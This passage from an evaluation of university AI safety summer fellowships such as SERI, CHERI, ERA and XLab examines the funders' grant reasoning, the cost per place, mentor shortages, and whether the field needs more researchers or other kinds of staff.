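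Some organisers doubted that applicants near the admissions cutoff were the right people to study. A commenter who had selected people for ML4Good expected the best three participants in a group of 15 to often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a comparison at the cutoff would not measure the programme's effect on those three. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That may be true, but nobody has measured it either, and a brilliant student might otherwise have gone into finance. The comparison can help a funder decide whether to pay for 35 places instead of 30, which is a narrower question than whether the programme should exist.

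Rejected applicants also go to other fellowships. Suppose everyone who narrowly missed a place at ERA got one at Pivotal, and vice versa. Near-miss studies of both programmes might then find no effect, even if many of these people would have left the field had neither programme existed. To detect such an effect, evaluators would have to record which applicants got into no fellowship.

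## Why have funders paid for these programmes, and does the field need more of them?

Funders of the first fellowships had no alumni records to judge by, so they had to rely on their assessment of the organisers. One fund published its reasons for doing so and its doubts.

### Early bets on CHERI and SERI

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations, mostly from effective altruists, for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its report *May 2021* (2021) explains a $34,064 grant for CHERI's first summer, which the organisers then planned to run for six weeks in Switzerland with up to ten students.

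Ozzie Gooen, who wrote up the grant, trusted the organisers to run it because effective altruists in Geneva had held in-person events without notable problems and had got a surprising number of prominent researchers interested in the long-term future. He was less sure who would take part, since the organisers still had to find more advisers and the strongest Swiss students might go to SERI or another programme that took applicants from anywhere. He also didn't expect much from the research. Summer projects often didn't seem directly useful to him, though he thought they were a sign of more useful work later. In the programme's favour, a similar summer programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had been good but too small, and it wasn't running in 2021. If the Swiss version worked, groups in other places could copy it.

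Other summer programmes soon ran out of room and referred four students to CHERI, and the fund paid $11,094 for their stipends, staff hours and retreat costs. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) wrote in *July 2021* that they were unsure how good the new programme was, but thought some students would learn just from having a somewhat structured place to do research. They also worried that leaving some students unpaid would cause bad feeling in the group. The referrals suggest that there were more good applicants than places that summer, but they are not evidence that Switzerland had many good applicants of its own.

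The $60,000 grant to SERI was an easier decision because people close to the Stanford group gave it glowing reviews and it already had senior mentors. The money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which pays for things universities tend not to fund. The grant also covered a conference and small grants to graduate students. Open Philanthropy was already funding SERI, but both Open Philanthropy and BERI wanted SERI to have more than one funder. Gooen noted that a second funder would add little if the Long-Term Future Fund simply deferred to Open Philanthropy about which groups deserved money. He made his own enquiries, although the people close to SERI who praised it were presumably well disposed towards it.

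### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent far more. Its published grants for the four programmes' fellowships come to about $7.4 million.

| Programme | Open Philanthropy's fellowship grants, by year of award |
|---|---|
| SERI | $210,000 (2021), $400,000 (2022) |
| CERI, later ERA | $509,543 (2022), $822,620 (2023), about $0.8 million (2024), $2.3 million (2025) |
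| CHERI, later Pivotal | $286,500 (2023), $866,446 (2024) |
| Chicago, later XLab | $207,000 (2022), $285,000 (2023), $301,800 (2024), $380,800 (2025) |

The grants do not all cover the same things. Open Philanthropy says that Chicago's first grant was for 18 months and that ERA's 2025 grant paid for two fellowships and a conference. The funder also revised some amounts later. Pivotal's grant rose from £663,000 to £686,000, the amount listed in *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships* (2024) by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. SERI could also draw on other money from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $1.5 million for education about global catastrophic risks and $630,000 for general support.

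The notes published with these grants are only a few sentences long. In 2021 Open Philanthropy said its money would pay for SERI's stipends. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* (2022) adds that the programme aims to match promising students with mentors. None of the notes reports results, even for renewals. The renewals suggest that the funder's staff thought well of the programmes, and they may hold unpublished evaluations, as Kidd said they do for MATS.

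The stated purpose of the grants changed over time. Open Philanthropy funded CERI in 2022 to enlarge the community of people motivated to improve the long-term future. Its 2023 note on ERA described a community focused on reducing global catastrophic risks. By 2025, according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025), the aim was to build capacity to address risks from transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society drastically. The programmes narrowed towards AI over the same years. Their main funder's priorities probably contributed, but ERA gave other reasons for its own shift.

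### What a place costs

If CERI's 2022 grant paid only for that summer's 24 fellows, each place cost about $21,000, of which the stipend was roughly a third. The same calculation for ERA's 31 fellows in 2023 gives about $26,500. An extra place in an existing programme can be much cheaper. The four that CHERI added in 2021 cost the Long-Term Future Fund less than $2,800 each, because the staff and schedule were already there.

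As a rule of thumb, Adam Gleave, another manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, said in 2021 that he would be very excited to buy an extra hour of the median junior AI safety researcher's time for $50, would weakly favour it at $100 and would lean against it at $200. Ten weeks at CERI cost $21,000 per fellow for about 400 hours, or $53 an hour, which is close to Gleave's $50. Most of the fellows were undergraduates, though, and if an hour of their research was worth a quarter as much as the median junior researcher's, the price was equivalent to $212 an hour, more than Gleave wanted to pay. The case for the grant therefore depends on what the fellows did afterwards.

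The cost of an additional researcher depends on both the cost of a place and the share of fellows who entered the field because of the summer. If that share was one in four for CERI, each additional researcher cost about $85,000, and if it was one in twenty, about $425,000. Nobody has measured the actual share. These figures also leave out any unpaid time from mentors, the hours rejected applicants spent on their forms, and any later funding. Pivotal Research's *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that about 70% of recent fellows continued with further funding.

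In an update on its grants for building the effective altruism movement, Open Philanthropy described the time of committed people on high-priority projects as scarcer than money, so money doesn't seem to have been its main worry. Its team also thought that the best tenth of its spending did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, even among grants worth making. Where a fellowship falls in that range therefore matters much more than whether each place costs $21,000 or $27,000.

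In 2026 Coefficient Giving reviewed a different set of grants, to organisations that help people into high-impact careers. It expected each dollar to produce about $5,500 of social benefit, but called such numbers early and uncertain, and noted that applicants varied widely in how they tracked their outcomes. At that rate, a $21,000 fellowship place would be worth more than $100 million. Such an estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, though a few careers may be that valuable. Coefficient Giving does not seem to have published a similar estimate for the summer fellowships.

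### Who will supervise them?

Funders were already worried about mentoring in 2021. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's larger grants that spring was $85,000 for AI Safety Camp, where people new to the field try out research. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the grant, had suspected for some time that a lack of mentoring explained some of the problems with the camp's research. Everyone at an earlier camp had produced a write-up, some code or something similar, but he could find no sign that any alignment researcher had commented on this work.

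Habryka then surveyed some past participants and concluded that the mentoring had not improved much. He funded the camp anyway. Some alumni reported very substantial benefits, none had noticed substantial harm, and there was enough demand for several such programmes. So a camp with weak mentoring can still be worth running, although its participants go without the feedback that he considered one of the most important things for a newcomer.

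Gleave thought the shortage of mentors might end in the near future, because more senior safety researchers were graduating, many of them wanted faculty jobs, and growth in the number of PhD candidates seemed to be slowing. He was writing about a grant of up to $200,000 to David Krueger's new AI safety lab at Cambridge, which appealed partly because it would train PhD students.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) reviewed about three years of posts and documents on hiring and training in the field. It found plenty of junior technical researchers but a shortage of senior ones who could supervise them, and research managers were especially hard to find. Żurek estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships in 2026, but she gave no basis for this, so the figure is best treated as a rough guess. The university programmes account for only a small part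 of it, since SERI, CHERI and CERI had 78 fellows between them in 2022.

Żurek noted that she had been in the field for only four months, and much of her material came from a few sources, mainly MATS. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reached the same conclusion about senior researchers. Because Żurek relied on these interviews, the two reports are not independent evidence. MATS found that organisations without enough senior researchers become extremely selective, because they can only take on juniors who need little supervision. It also found that AI automation was making this worse by raising the standard a human researcher must meet to be useful.

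Summer fellowships may not be what the field lacks most. If 2,500 fellows each spent an hour a week with a mentor for ten weeks, the mentoring would take 25,000 hours, about what 14 people work in a year. That is a lot to ask of busy researchers, but many mentors can share it, whereas a junior employee needs supervision all year. A fellowship can therefore expand fairly easily while the number of jobs where its graduates could keep learning stays the same.

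Research managers may help ease the shortage. Żurek argued that they needn't be great researchers, and that some people who plan to do research would achieve more by managing others. ERA's summer fellowship already gives staff practice in this role. Some fellows found their managers too junior, but new managers need a way to gain experience.

### More researchers, or other people?

In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers disagreed about whether the field needed more people. Bergal and colleagues reported that when Evan Hubinger supported a software engineer's master's degree in machine learning, he wrote that AI safety "absolutely needs more researchers right now". Habryka thought learning how to make progress on vague problems was substantially more important, because additional researchers struggled to find anywhere to contribute. Gleave preferred ten researchers producing 1.1 units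 of work each to eleven producing one unit each. The total is the same, but every extra person adds to the work of communicating, and a field's reputation depends partly on its average member.

Hubinger and Habryka could both have been right if the field was short of people who could find their own research problems. Fellowships where students design their own projects at least test for that ability.

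People later disagreed about whether the talent funnel, the sequence of courses, fellowships and jobs through which people enter the field, produces the right kind of people. Clay, who counted the alumni of nine fellowships, argued in 2025 that the funnel focused too much on research. He knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for non-researchers, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet leadership, policy expertise and media engagement ranked highest when 25 leaders in effective altruism were surveyed about which skills were most valuable to recruit for. Clay thought that someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might be outstanding in government or advocacy but conclude that research is the only way into the field.

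A commenter with a lot of hiring experience disagreed about management jobs, and would hire a researcher who had moved into management over an experienced manager from a technology company. The commenter thought the researcher could learn to manage people, but the manager probably couldn't learn enough of the technical side to set priorities well. A mathematician who had taught technical skills to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation agreed, because all of those students had dropped out.

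This is a good argument for choosing technical people to lead technical teams, but a much weaker one for finance, events or press work. Żurek reported anecdotally that many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. She also cited an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, too few to look at every promising project. Some research fellows, including Catherine Brewer, have gone on to work for funders, but research proposals would be a poor way to select people for a programme meant to train grantmakers.

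Żurek still thought that new programmes could do a lot of good, provided they recruited more senior people or filled the remaining gaps. On that view, summer programmes for undergraduates who want to be researchers are among the weaker candidates for expansion.

The most visible argument for more programmes is the demand for places. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so programmes must be turning away some promising people more or less by chance. But this demand comes from students, and employers may not want the graduates. Żurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so funding more places at those programmes would not obviously lead to more fellows.

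Another argument is that time may be short. Żurek thought the field might have to grow very fast to solve alignment before it is too late. If so, Kidd's aim of getting capable people started sooner matters more. Gleave expected that the fund's PhD grants had mostly helped people start sooner, and had seldom changed anyone's long-run career. However, urgency is a better reason for training experienced people than for training undergraduates. A second-year student who spends the summer of 2026 at Cambridge may not be ready to supervise anyone for several years, and MATS's interviews suggest that the standard for useful human work is already rising.

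The most hopeful argument is that fellows eventually add to the supply of jobs and mentors. Pivotal's alumni founded Catalyze Impact, which helps other people start AI safety organisations, and MATS says that a tenth of its alumni from before 2025 have founded an organisation. A mentor who takes two fellows each summer for five years trains ten people. Only two of them need to become mentors for the shortage to start shrinking, since one replaces the original mentor. SERI's first fellows finished in 2020 and CHERI's and CERI's in 2021, so the programmes could now count how many of those fellows supervise anyone.
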